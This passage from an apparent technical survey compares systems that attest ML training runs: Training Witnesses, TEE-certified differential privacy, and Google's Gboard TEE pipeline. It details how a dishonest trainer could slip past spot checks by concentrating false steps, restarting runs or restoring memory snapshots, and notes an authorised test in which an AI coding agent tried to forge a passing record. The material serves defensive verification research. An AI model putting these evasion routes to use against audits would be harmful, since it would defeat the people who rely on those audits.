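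Neither Laminator nor PAL*M uses a ledger. Laminator's bundle goes to the verifier, and PAL*M returns its quote to whoever requested the operation. PAL*M mentions a transparency log as a place to publish quotes but does not implement one. A seller could therefore run the same model on the same prompt twenty times and show only the best reply. To make this harder, PAL*M suggests that verifiers publish random numbers that soon expire and require one in each inference attestation. This would limit the seller to the attempts that fit before the number expires. PAL*M does not propose the same for training, where a timestamp would show only that the attestation was recent.

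Both systems use hardware signatures, but they attest once per training run, not once per step. The GPT-2 run lasted nearly seven hours and produced one quote. Obtaining the CPU and GPU attestations took about a second, while GPT-2 needed about 1.4 seconds to process 32 records. Obtaining both attestations after every 32-record batch would therefore add roughly 70% to training time, not counting the time to hash the weights at each step. Reusing the GPU's token would probably save part of that second, but the weights would still have to be hashed.

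## Training Witnesses and TEE-Certified DP: recording every step and checking a sample

Two systems from September 2026 monitor every training step with less overhead than repeating PAL*M's attestation after each batch. Both recompute only a random sample of steps, and the trainer must commit to each result before learning whether it will be checked. Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma, signs a record of every step with obfuscated software rather than a trusted chip. *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, by Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), uses a hardware TEE that monitors every step but issues a single certificate at the end. Neither system writes to a transparency log or a blockchain.

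### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of spot check in 2021 as proof-of-learning. According to *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a newer audit method, the trainer saves the settings, the batch indices and intermediate copies of the weights, and a verifier replays selected updates. Shavit describes how an inspector could use this method to check that the starting weights look random, choose several pairs of saved copies a fixed number of steps apart, and repeat the training between each pair. For the single-weight model, the inspector might pick step 2, load the weight 7 and the state 6, train on batch 3, and check that the weight becomes 3.5.

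The main burden is storing the copies. A model with two billion weights takes up 8 GB at four bytes per weight, and the popular Adam optimizer keeps two more numbers for every weight. Liu and Sharma consider such frequent copying impractical at scale.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to avoid some of this work in 2023 with proof-of-training-data. For a short time after a training step, a model fits that step's batch unusually well, so a verifier can test whether the model shows traces of the declared data in the declared order. But a model also trained on undeclared data can still show all the expected traces. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method could not reliably detect added data. Zero-knowledge proofs would cover every step, but they are still too slow for routine training of large models.

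Replaying a sample of steps works because cheating usually takes many steps. Suppose a system replays each step independently with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step. Then k false steps all go undetected with probability (1 − p)^k.

| False steps | Chance that all escape, 1% replayed | Chance that all escape, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
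| 500 | 0.7% | practically zero |

At a 1% sampling rate, a trainer who hides one forbidden book in a single batch will therefore almost certainly go undetected. Sampling provides much better evidence about the bulk of a training run than about any one document.

### Why an honest replay can give a different answer

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of GPUs, and can vary even between runs on the same machine. Shavit points out that two runs of the same updates would therefore gradually diverge.

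Comparing hashes then fails, because a rounding difference in one weight changes the whole hash. A verifier can require hardware and software that always add numbers in the same order, but *OVIG*'s review found that such techniques can raise costs or change the normal training environment. *OVIG* instead compares gradients computed on different hardware and accepts differences up to a limit measured in honest runs.

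Any such limit also lets a dishonest trainer push the model slightly in a chosen direction at every step without exceeding the limit. Liu and Sharma avoid the problem by replaying the work on the machine that originally did it. Ge and colleagues compare a GPU with a CPU, so they have to allow small differences, and they keep a running total of those differences.

### What Training Witnesses records

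Liu and Sharma designed their system for machine-learning research, where conferences receive far more papers than anyone can reproduce. A researcher marks the training step in the code, and the software writes a record each time it runs. For step 2 of the single-weight model, which takes the weight from 7 to 3.5, the record has these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Before the step | fingerprint of the weight 7, hash of the state 6, two hashes of batch 3 |
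| After the step | fingerprint of the weight 3.5, hash of the state 7 |
| Draw | a number between 0 and 1, computed from the parts above and the previous record |
| Replay, if the draw selects this step | one weight from the original result and the same weight from the replay |
| Checkpoint, if the trainer saves one | hash of all the weights, plus a few individual weights |

At a 1% rate, the software replays a step if the draw is 0.01 or less. The draw depends on the step's result, so the trainer cannot learn whether a step will be replayed before deciding what to do in it. To replay a step, the software runs the declared step again from the old weights, then compares the new fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.

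All this happens on the trainer's own GPU during training. The verifier reads the finished record and checks the signatures, the draws and the recorded outcomes of the replays, but does not repeat any training. In the tests, the verifier needed only one processor core, and its memory use stayed constant however long the record grew.

A dishonest trainer could hide training text inside the program, where the batch hashes would not cover it. To prevent this, Training Witnesses takes the compiled program that JAX or PyTorch produces for the GPU, measures its size and signs it. Every replay uses that same compiled program, which cannot access variables elsewhere in the trainer's code.

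### Fingerprints of the weights

To fingerprint the model at every step without hashing all of it, the software multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, randomly chosen matrix Q with far fewer columns, then hashes the much smaller product θQ.

If a row has three weights, 3, 1.5 and 6, and Q is the single column 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, the row's fingerprint is their product, 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Changing any one weight changes the 5. To keep it at 5, a cheat has to change at least two weights, for example by raising the first to 4 and lowering the second to 0.5. In general, if Q has l columns, a cheat has to alter at least l + 1 weights in a row to keep the fingerprint unchanged. With rows of 2,048 weights and Q at 1% of that width, l is 21, so the cheat has to alter at least 22.

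A trainer might also prepare an honest record, then publish a different model with the same fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tested this attack on a 100-million-parameter model. They used an optimizer to try to change the model's output on some texts without changing its fingerprint or its output on other texts. Every altered model they report had a detectably different fingerprint. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker might find a better method.

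The paper does not fully resolve a problem with the hash. The verifier must compute the published model's fingerprint, probably on a different chip, where rounding could change the last digits of θQ and therefore its hash. The experiments compare fingerprints with a tolerance of about one part in 100,000, but hashes cannot be compared that way. The software may round θQ before hashing it, although the published procedure does not include this step.

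### Searching the batches

Each record contains a secure hash of the batch and a second, searchable set of hashes, one for every passage of L tokens (the numbers that stand for pieces of text). For example, if L = 2, the software could multiply the first token of each passage by 10 and add the second, so the batch 4, 3, 2 would give 43 and 32. The real calculation uses longer passages and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.

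To check whether the trainer used the passage "3, 2", anyone can compute its hash, 32, and look for it in the records. If the hash is missing, that is evidence that the passage was not used, and a researcher can use such evidence to show that a test did not leak into the training data. The search finds only exact text, so if the trainer rewrites the test questions so that no passage of L tokens survives, none of the hashes match. The searchable hashes also let outsiders test guesses about private data, such as whether a particular letter was in the training set.

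### How many false steps could pass

If a trainer using an optimizer such as Adam secretly substitutes another batch, the optimizer state changes along with the weights. A replay exposes the false step because it compares the whole state, so the simple figure of 0.99^k applies.

The guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who leaves the state alone and alters only the weights, in a way that preserves the fingerprint. The replay then has to find the change by comparing one random weight. Liu and Sharma's general bound on the chance that one false step passes is roughly

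max(1 − p, 1 − p × g/N),

where N is the number of weights and g is the smallest number that a hidden change must alter. With p = 0.01, g = 22 and N = 2.02 billion, the bound guarantees detection only about once in nine billion false steps, so it allows even 500 of them to pass almost every time. This is a worst case, and altering 22 weights out of two billion would rarely achieve much. If the trainer altered every weight, the one in the comparison would always differ and the odds would return to 0.99 per step.

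In experiments that inserted, removed or replaced training sequences, detection rates closely matched the theory. At a 1% replay rate, the system detected replaced data almost every time at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run. A trainer who packed the same sequences into a few batches would create far fewer false steps and have a much better chance of escaping detection.

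A trainer could also keep restarting until a dishonest run happens to pass. Liu and Sharma require each attempt to use its own registered random number, and count an abandoned run as a failure. They say cheating would take about 100 full training runs on average, but this does not follow from a 1% replay rate. At that rate, a trainer who falsifies 100 steps would need fewer than three attempts on average, and one who falsifies 500 would need about 150. The protection therefore depends on someone counting the attempts, for example through a ledger entry made before each run.

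### A signer made of software

The records form a signed hash chain, and each key signs only one record. The software hashes the current key to derive the next one, then discards the old one. Someone who steals the key at step 500 can forge later records but cannot sign new versions of the first 499.

Liu and Sharma hide the keys with white-box cryptography, which scrambles the signing program's code to try to stop the trainer who runs it from extracting them. A verifier has to trust that the trainer cannot extract the keys, copy the code into another program or change what the signing program does. A trainer who did any of these could invent an entire training history, including successful replays, and the verifier would accept it because the verifier repeats no training.

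The verifier also relies on the program to ensure that the weights don't change between steps, since the fingerprint alone cannot prove this. The program shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code. It checks its own functions for tampering each time it runs them, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort".

Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and this test rules out only fairly easy attacks. A trainer who controls the machine could presumably save the program's entire memory before a false step and restore it if the draw selects that step. Moving the signer into a TEE would make its keys much harder to steal, but the signer would still need protection against having an old state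 restored. Their formal analysis allows a zero-knowledge proof system to replace the signer, which would remove the need to trust hidden keys, but they chose obfuscated software for speed.

### Tests from 100 million to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma trained GPT-style language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters and replayed 1% of steps. The largest model, split across two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a small part of a full training run for a model of that size.

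The main sources of overhead were copying the optimizer state to ordinary memory, in case of a replay, and writing the records. When a model is split across GPUs, the software does much of its copying while the GPUs wait for data from each other. It does not copy the old weights, because it can recover them by subtracting the update.

Copying the state less often would save time, but the software would have to replay all the steps since the last copy to reach the selected one. If a copy takes a tenth as long as a training step, Liu and Sharma's overhead formula gives a best interval of about four or five steps between copies. Copying and extra replay would add about 4% to the time for each step, compared with 10% for copying at every step.

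The exact replay has had less testing. In a very short run of a 100-million-parameter model, the training loss was identical to the last digit with and without the system on the same hardware. A large cluster has more sources of variation, and if it had to use slower, repeatable calculations, the slowdown would add to the 19%.

### The leaderboard

Liu and Sharma also released a public leaderboard for certified training runs. The trainer's machine streams each record to the website during training. The site verifies the chain and compares the passage hashes with its collection of known datasets. Visitors can see which datasets appear in the run and what share of the text the site has identified. The site also lists unverified runs, for which visitors have to trust the trainer.

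Streaming makes it harder to rewrite a run, because the site already has the earlier records. But visitors have to trust the operator, since the site signs the result after verification and stores it in an ordinary database, and the published design includes no witnesses or consistency proofs that would expose a deletion. Evaluation scores also need some caution, because the site can check a test's recorded inputs and outputs but does not verify the scoring.

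### A TEE in charge of an ordinary GPU

Ge and colleagues address the kind of cheating that hospital A tried in the VerifiableFL example, where it left out the noise that protects privacy. They consider a company that promises to train with differential privacy but would get a better model without it. At each step, the company is supposed to limit the size of every example's gradient to a maximum C, which is called clipping, and then add noise to the average:

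update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size.

Suppose the single-weight model has a weight of 10 and the batch contains 6 and 1. The gradients are 4 and 9. If C is 5, clipping reduces the 9 to 5, and the average is 4.5. Adding noise of 0.5 makes the update 5. Subtracting half of that from the weight gives 7.5.

Doing all this inside a CPU's TEE would be secure but slow, and most GPUs in use have no TEE of their own. Ge and colleagues therefore leave the gradients to an ordinary GPU and keep everything else under the TEE's control:

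1. The TEE specifies the batch. The GPU computes the clipped average, 4.5, and submits it.
2. The TEE checks that the submission is no larger than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding, and draws a hidden random number to decide whether to audit the step.
3. The TEE releases the seed for the noise. The TEE and the GPU each add the noise and update their own copy of the model to 7.5.
4. If the TEE selected the step, it recomputes the 4.5 in the background while training continues.

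The TEE issues a certificate only if every audit succeeds. It releases the seed after the GPU has submitted its result, so the company cannot choose a gradient to cancel the noise. The company also cannot run the noise program a hundred times and keep the most convenient output, as hospital A could. The certificate covers the whole run, so an outside auditor does not receive a signed record of each step.

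Earlier systems, including GINN and TrustFL, used TEEs to spot-check GPUs. Ge and colleagues mainly add an estimate of how much a company could still gain by cheating between the checks.

### What the company could still gain

The company can falsify only the gradients. It could secretly train a second model without noise, then submit gradients that pull the certified model towards the second one. In the example, the company might submit 5 instead of 4.5. An audit of that step would detect this easily, because the difference is 10% of C, but the TEE audits only a tenth of the steps.

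At that rate, the chance that 50 false steps all escape detection is 0.5%. Ge and colleagues tested how much a company would gain if 50 did escape, with the steps timed to suit the attacker. The certified model improved by less than one point on every task except one using shopping records, where it gained about 2.3 points. On the two datasets they checked for privacy leaks, the false steps did not make it measurably easier to tell whose data the model had learned from.

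A company that wanted to expose one person's data could do far more damage. In the worst case, M false steps in a run of T steps on N records multiply the privacy loss, ε, by roughly 2N√(M/T). Ge and colleagues write that this factor can reach hundreds. For their experiment on Quora question pairs, with 363,846 records and 14,210 steps, the formula gives a factor of about 43,000 for 50 false steps, which leaves no useful privacy guarantee. A single false step gives a factor of about 6,000 and goes undetected nine times out of ten.

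They reply that a company has no reason to do this, since exposing one person would not improve the model. The company also already holds the data and could leak it more easily in other ways. That answer is reasonable for a regulator worried about a company cutting corners. But the certificate then supports the claim that cheating would have brought the company little benefit, which is weaker than the claim that the model has the promised level of privacy.

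### Error budgets

The GPU and the TEE's CPU round differently, so the TEE might recompute an honestly reported 4.5 as 4.5001. The difference is usually tiny but occasionally about ten times larger, mostly when an example's gradient is right at the clipping limit. A strict tolerance would stop honest runs, but loosening it would let the company cheat a little at every step.

Ge and colleagues handle this with what they call ledgers. These are running totals inside the TEE, not public records. For RoBERTa, a language model used for classification, the rules for an audited step are:

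| Difference, as a share of C | What the TEE does |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.16% | accepts the step and adds the difference to a total, stopping the run if the total exceeds 8.8% |
| Over 0.16% | repeats the calculation at higher precision |
| Up to about 1.2% at higher precision | accepts the step but stops the run if this has happened more than 25 times |
| Over about 1.2% at higher precision | stops the run |

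A company that cheated by just under 0.16% at every step would use up the first total after about 55 audits, or roughly 550 steps.

The formal guarantee therefore has two parts. Each step with a difference large enough to fail an audit has the usual 0.9 chance of escaping detection. For smaller differences, the probability that a run passes with a combined deviation of more than 5.48 times C is at most 5%. The limit is 9.50 times C for GPT-2 and 2.51 times C for an image model. In further experiments, a total deviation of C moved the model about as far as one fully forged step, so the tolerance lets through the equivalent of roughly three to ten forged steps. If a company forged the equivalent of 40 steps and ten of them fell within the tolerance, the chance of detection would fall from 98.5% to 95.8%.

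The thresholds apply to a particular combination of GPU and CPU software, so a company that changes its type of GPU has to measure them again. Ge and colleagues aimed to stop fewer than one honest run in a thousand. After setting the thresholds, they tested them on only one new run, which passed comfortably.

### Audit rates and overhead

The TEE ran on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, using 64 virtual CPUs and 512 GB of memory, alongside one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The language models were GPT-2 (small and medium) and RoBERTa (base and large). The table compares each job with the same private training on the GPU without verification.

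| Models | Lower audit rate | Slowdown | Higher audit rate | Slowdown | Training entirely in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two sizes | 10% | 4–7% | 15% | 12–18% | about 8–9 times as long |
| RoBERTa, two sizes | 10% | 11–15% | 15% | 24–30% | about 8–9 times as long |
| WideResNet (images) | 2% | 13% | 5% | 31% | 20 times as long |

The slowdown rises sharply once the audits need more CPU time than is available during training. If the CPU takes nine times as long as the GPU to run a step, auditing 10% of steps keeps the CPU busy for 90% of the training time, mostly in the background. At 15%, the audits need 135% of the training time, so the GPU has to wait. With a faster GPU, or several GPUs sharing one CPU, this would happen at a lower audit rate.

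The language models were also easier to supervise than their size suggests, because Ge and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA. The GPU sent gradients to the TEE only for a small adapter. In full training, the GPU would have to send a gradient as large as the model at every step, and the TEE would have to update every weight.

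## Google's keyboard models: attested training in production

Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on text that people type, and says it adds enough noise to hide any one person's contribution. Ge and colleagues wanted a TEE to certify this kind of promise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that runs Gboard's training inside TEEs based on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Google also develops the Gemini models, so Gboard is the nearest known case of a company with a frontier lab adopting attested training.

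The system combines hardware attestation with a public transparency log. The log lists the programs that may process users' data but does not record the training steps those programs carry out.

### Privacy as the motive

Gboard uses small language models to predict the next word, correct mistakes and complete sentences. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) explains that training on users' data improves these features, but the data needs protection.

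Google previously trained the models on the phones themselves through federated learning, with several thousand phones in each round. It also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a server add up the phones' changes to the model without seeing any individual phone's changes, as described in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). By late 2024, Google had trained more than thirty Gboard models with differential privacy, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024).

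That guarantee depended on Google's servers adding the noise as claimed. Google could have left it out, as hospital A did in the VerifiableFL example, and users had no way to check. They could inspect the software on their phones, with considerable effort, but not the software on the servers.

Google built the new system to close this gap. Users want to know that nobody at Google can read what they typed and that the finished model will not reveal it. Confirming these two things does not require a full account of how Google made the model.

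### From counting words to training models

Google first used this approach for statistics. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed the general design, in which phones encrypt their data so that only approved programs in TEEs can read it. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reported its first use in Gboard, to find popular words missing from the keyboard's dictionary.

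The program counts new words across many phones, adds noise to the counts, and releases only the words whose noisy counts are above a threshold. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Google's earlier method took weeks and often found nothing new in less widely used languages, because each phone had to add its own noise before uploading.

The privacy guarantee also improved. In differential privacy, ε limits how much one phone's data can change the probability of any result, roughly to a factor of e^ε. Against a server that inspected individual uploads, the earlier method guaranteed an ε of 10 per phone per day, which allows a factor of about 22,000. The new method guarantees an ε of ln 3 per phone per week, which allows a factor of 3. This comparison somewhat understates the earlier method's privacy, because its guarantee was strong as long as the server did not inspect individual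 uploads.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) describes the system's extension to Recorder, an app for Google's Pixel phones. A language model with 4 billion parameters runs inside a TEE and sorts transcripts by topic, and Google sees only noisy totals. The model answers questions about the transcripts but is not trained on them. Van Overveldt and Ramage had expected to apply the technique to training "soon", and the paper on training followed about 18 months after their announcement.

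### From the phone to the training program

When Google wants to train on text recently typed on a phone, its server sends the phone a public encryption key and an access policy that specifies which programs may decrypt the text. A key management service running on a cluster of TEEs holds the matching private key.

Before uploading anything, the phone checks the service's hardware attestation and proofs that a public transparency log includes the service's software and the access policy. If these checks succeed, the phone encrypts the text, binds it to the policy and uploads it. Google can then keep the encrypted text in ordinary storage.

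Training starts days later:

1. Google starts a "root" TEE, which sends its attestation to the key service.
2. The key service compares the root's firmware, kernel, operating system and program container with the values in the policy. It releases the decryption keys only if they all match.
3. The root runs the training program, whose full Python code is in the policy, and refuses to run any other.
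4. For larger jobs, the root shares the work with other TEEs, after checking their measurements against the policy too.

The phone needs to verify only the key service, which then verifies the root, which verifies the workers, so the training machines do not have to be running when the phone uploads its data.

Google signs every policy and every version of the key service's software, then publishes the signatures in a log, which Eichner and colleagues name as Rekor. Anyone who watches Rekor for entries signed with Google's key can therefore find every program that any phone might accept. In a simpler version of the design, each phone kept its own record of what it had accepted, so an auditor might have had to examine every phone to get a complete list.

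Google also has a strong reason to use the log, because phones will not send data under a policy that is missing from it. But Google also writes the keyboard app that performs this check. Eichner and colleagues note that such apps may be proprietary and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce them from source code. Google publishes the code for the check, but users still have to trust that their copy of Gboard runs it.

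### A failure in round 206

Google could try to learn more than the policy allows by interrupting the training program and rerunning parts of it. Daly and colleagues explain their protection against this with an example program that trains for 1,000 rounds. The program releases a noisy copy of the model to Google every ten rounds and saves an encrypted recovery file at the end of every round. This file typically contains the latest weights, the round number and the schedule of which phones' data to use when.

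If the root TEE fails during round 206, a new one can restart from the files saved after rounds 200 to 205, but not from any earlier file.

Restarting after round 195 would be dangerous because the program would repeat rounds 196 to 200 and release the round-200 model again with fresh noise. Suppose the single-weight model's weight is 3 without noise, and the first release is 3.6. If Google forces two more releases and gets 2.5 and 2.9, the three releases average exactly 3, and the noise no longer hides the true weight. Restarting after round 200 is harmless because Google has not yet seen any results from rounds 201 to 206.

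To enforce this rule, the key service keeps a short entry for each program. The entry identifies the recovery file saved with the program's latest release, and the root TEE can release a model only if it updates the entry in the same operation. Google stores the recovery files but cannot read or alter them because the root encrypts and signs them.

Google might instead try to erase the key service's memory to remove its record of the first release. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the entries and the decryption keys are in the same database, which exists only in the memory of the TEEs. Several TEEs hold copies, so the database survives if one fails. But restarting the whole cluster to erase the entries would also destroy the keys, and nobody could decrypt the phones' data again.

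The same entries make it harder to train many models and publish only the most convenient one. The root accepts a program only on its first run or when it continues from an accepted recovery file. Google could still compare the models released during one run. It could also write a policy that lists several programs, but anyone reading the log would see the additional programs.

### What the public can see

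The log lets outsiders see which programs Google may run on the uploaded text. They can read the Python code and check that it clips each person's contribution, adds noise and stops if the privacy loss exceeds a stated maximum. They can also rebuild the root and worker software from source and compare the hashes.

But the log does not show that a permitted program ever ran. It has no per-round entries and no hash of the finished model, and Daly and colleagues do not describe any other public record that connects a particular Gboard model to its training run. VerifiableFL lets an auditor trace a model back to its data, but someone who extracted a Gboard model from their phone could not do this with the log.

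Google can also keep some inputs secret. The operator can load settings and other information into the program when it starts, including private code that prepares each user's data. Eichner and colleagues mention proprietary model designs and starting weights as other examples.

This secrecy does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Even if the private code does a bad or malicious job of turning one person's text into a list of numbers, the public program still clips the result and adds noise, which keeps that person's influence on the model within the limit. The public program must ensure that the private code handles one person at a time and retains nothing between people. For the analytics system, Cheu and colleagues leave the exact preparation code out of the access policy because they do not need to prove what it does.

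The missing information matters much more to someone who wants to know how Google made the model. A starting weight of 10 could come from earlier training on a book that Google had no right to use, without weakening the privacy guarantee. Google could also upload invented text from phones that do not exist. The design does not need to prove that the data came from real people, because differential privacy is supposed to protect real users even if everyone else in the dataset is fake.

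Google could probably add a lineage record without much difficulty. In the paper's example, the root TEE already signs a recovery file after each round, which typically contains the current weights. If the TEE also signed the weights' hash together with the previous round's hash, and Google published the result, outsiders would have a chain covering every round, though they would still need hashes of the starting weights and the data. Such a chain would do little for Gboard's users, and Google has not announced plans to publish one.

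### More phones and less noise

The new system trained on data from many more phones. For a Japanese model, Google's old system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning they were charging, were connected to Wi-Fi and had enough battery. Only 8.5 million of them contributed, while 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

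In the new system, phones only had to prepare and upload their data, and interruptions became rare. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them in a run with the same number of rounds and phones per round as the old one. Each run needed 19.5 million contributions, so the old system used each participating phone 2.3 times on average, while the new one used each upload 1.1 times.

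Using each phone less often reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy. Spacing out its contributions helps too. The old system had to use whichever phones were available, which favoured those that spent more time on a charger. The new one has all the data before training starts and can plan the best schedule. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems after 5,000 rounds of training an English model:

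| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of the same phone's data | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a privacy budget of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The privacy budget, measured in zCDP, limits how much the released models can reveal about one person's data, and a lower number means stronger privacy. The noise multiplier is the amount of noise relative to the largest contribution the program accepts from one phone. The new system needed a little over half as much noise for the same budget.

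Google then tested an English model on real users. Each test group had 3.5 million devices and received either the current production model or a version trained in TEEs. The best TEE-trained version had a privacy budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. The two performed about equally well on the main usability measures, including typing speed and how often people changed Gboard's suggestions.

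This is good evidence that Google could strengthen the guarantee without making the keyboard worse. It does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the new models are also more accurate, since the usability results were neutral. The budgets are upper limits, so the production model did not necessarily reveal three times as much. Some older Gboard models had stricter stated limits than 0.215, going down to 0.0144 in the range that Daly, Eichner and colleagues gave in 2024. Users of those models had to trust Google that the servers had added the noise, whereas outsiders can check the code that adds it in the new system.

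### Where the speed came from

The TEE-trained English model took three weeks to train, while the previous production model took two months. The speedup comes from running the rounds on servers, not from attestation. The old system had to find thousands of suitable phones for every round, send them the model and wait for their results. The Japanese model took 38 days to complete 3,000 rounds, or about 18 minutes per round. The new system collects the data once and can then run one round after another.

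TEEs probably made the servers somewhat slower. Eichner and colleagues found in early measurements that the overhead was much larger for programs that move a lot of data than for those that mostly compute, but they gave no figures. Daly and colleagues did not compare their system with the same training on unprotected servers, so the overhead of attestation for Gboard is unknown.

Attestation did make the move possible. Without it, Google would have had to collect people's typed text in a form its staff could read, which federated learning was meant to avoid. The relevant alternative for Google was therefore training on phones, which is slower than training in TEEs. A company that already trains on its own servers, with data it can read, would not get the same gain in speed.

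### Limits of the Gboard system

The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as GPT-2, the largest model in the VerifiableFL experiments. The old phone-based system had a practical limit of 10 to 20 million parameters. The phones' memory no longer limits model size, but the new system has not yet trained a model too large for the old one.

The reported experiments used as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs in the worker TEEs, and that communication between the root and the workers could become a bottleneck. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* reports similar limits in Google's analytics system, which runs only on CPUs and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. It lists NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPUs as future options. Help Net Security's *Google plans to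 give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes Private AI Compute, which Google already uses to answer some users' queries in isolated hardware, but that service runs Gemini models that are already trained.

Training also has a time limit, because the key service deletes its decryption keys after a set period so that Google cannot keep using old data. If the keys last 30 days and Google spends six days collecting data, the program has 24 days to produce its results. Waiting for more phones leaves less time to train, which could seriously constrain a larger model.

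Users cannot verify that the deletion happens on time. A TEE has no trusted clock of its own, so the key service relies on the time reported by Google's machines. The service never lets its clock run backwards, and phones reject new keys with the wrong date. But Google could slow the clock after the phones have uploaded their data, and the old keys would last longer than promised.

The system also depends on the TEEs keeping secrets from the company that operates them. Guo and colleagues' exclave would not help, because its operator can read everything inside. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware and had not added specific defences against side channels. In 2025, Cheu and colleagues still listed possible leaks, including program timing, memory access patterns and the length of encrypted data. Google's staff would need considerable skill to exploit these leaks, and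 Google would be risking its reputation. Still, the system gives users less protection against a determined attack from inside Google than the phrase "provably private" suggests.

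## What attestation would cost in a frontier training run

Reported overheads for attested training range from under 0.01% in Laminator's longest run to 140% in the Oasis demonstration. They vary this widely mostly because people measured different things.

| System | What it attests | How often | Who signs | Where the record is kept | Largest model tested | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
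| VerifiableFL | code, inputs and outputs of an operation | each operation in a round | virtual TPM in an AMD confidential virtual machine | storage service | 124 million parameters | 5–11% |
| Atlas prototype | a pipeline operation | once per operation | key inside an Intel TDX virtual machine | transparency log | about 2 billion | under 8% |
| Verifiable Compute | data, code and results of a job | depends on the developer | notary inside a TEE | manifest, optionally anchored on the Hedera blockchain | no benchmark published | about 10%, from a talk |
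| Oasis | a fine-tuning job | once per job | virtual machine's key, attested by an AMD chip | repository, with hashes on the Oasis blockchain | 8 billion | 140% on a 12-second job |
| AICert | a fine-tuning job | once per job | Microsoft's virtual TPM | file on the trainer's computer | no benchmark published | no measurement |
| Laminator | one property of a model or dataset | once per property | Intel SGX | sent to the verifier | 2 million in the longest run | up to 0.3% for training |
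| PAL*M | one property of a model or dataset | once per operation | Intel TDX | returned to whoever asked | 8 billion | 0.01–6% for training and fine-tuning |
| Training Witnesses | a training step | every step, with 1% replayed | obfuscated software | trainer's machine or a leaderboard's database | 2.02 billion | up to 19% |
| TEE-Certified DP | a private training run | one certificate per run | AMD SEV-SNP | certificate only | GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa large | 4–15% for language models with 10% of steps audited |
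| Google's Gboard system | programs that may process users' text | each policy and software version | Google signs the log entries, and AMD or Intel chips attest the machines | transparency log | 10 million | no measurement |

VerifiableFL and PAL*M both trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but their reported slowdowns, nearly 10% and 0.01% respectively, can't be compared directly. VerifiableFL measured its slowdown against an ordinary machine. PAL*M's baseline was already running in confidential mode, so its figure covers only the hashing and attestation. VerifiableFL also moved the model between several machines in every round, while PAL*M used one.

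Relative overhead depends as much on the length of the job as on the baseline. The delay in the 12-second Oasis job was probably mostly fixed, so it would be a very small fraction of a long run. Hardware can also change the relative overhead. For example, the overhead of TEE-Certified DP's audits would be higher when measured against training on a faster GPU.

A frontier lab would need to know the overhead of each part of attestation: encrypting data in transit, hashing it, signing the hashes, writing to a ledger and auditing the records. Encryption is likely to add the most. An attested run needs encryption, or at least the authentication that comes with it, because otherwise someone could alter the data as it moves between chips.

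### Confidential mode during inference

NVIDIA's GPUs calculate at almost full speed in confidential mode. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 runs at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from data and commands that leave the chip.

Measured overheads for inference vary widely. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, a Hopper GPU. Confidential mode had a throughput overhead of 62.8% when the server handled one request at a time and 35.0% when it handled 64 together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports overheads of 1% to 3% on well-configured B200s. This agrees with NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which claims 98% of unprotected performance.

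The newer chip probably explains only part of the gap, because Asad and Grunseid also measured 34% to 39% on a B200 with unmodified serving software. The CPU sends the GPU work in many small pieces, and confidential mode encrypts each command. This mode raised the time to submit each piece from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that imitated a language model, the CPU made about 181 submissions per text-generation step, and the step took 2.4 times as long. When the CPU submitted the whole step as one prepared bundle, the slowdown fell to 4%.

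A large training step lasts seconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds in submitting work matters much less. But the GPUs exchange far more data with one another during training, and confidential mode has to protect all of it.

### Training on several GPUs

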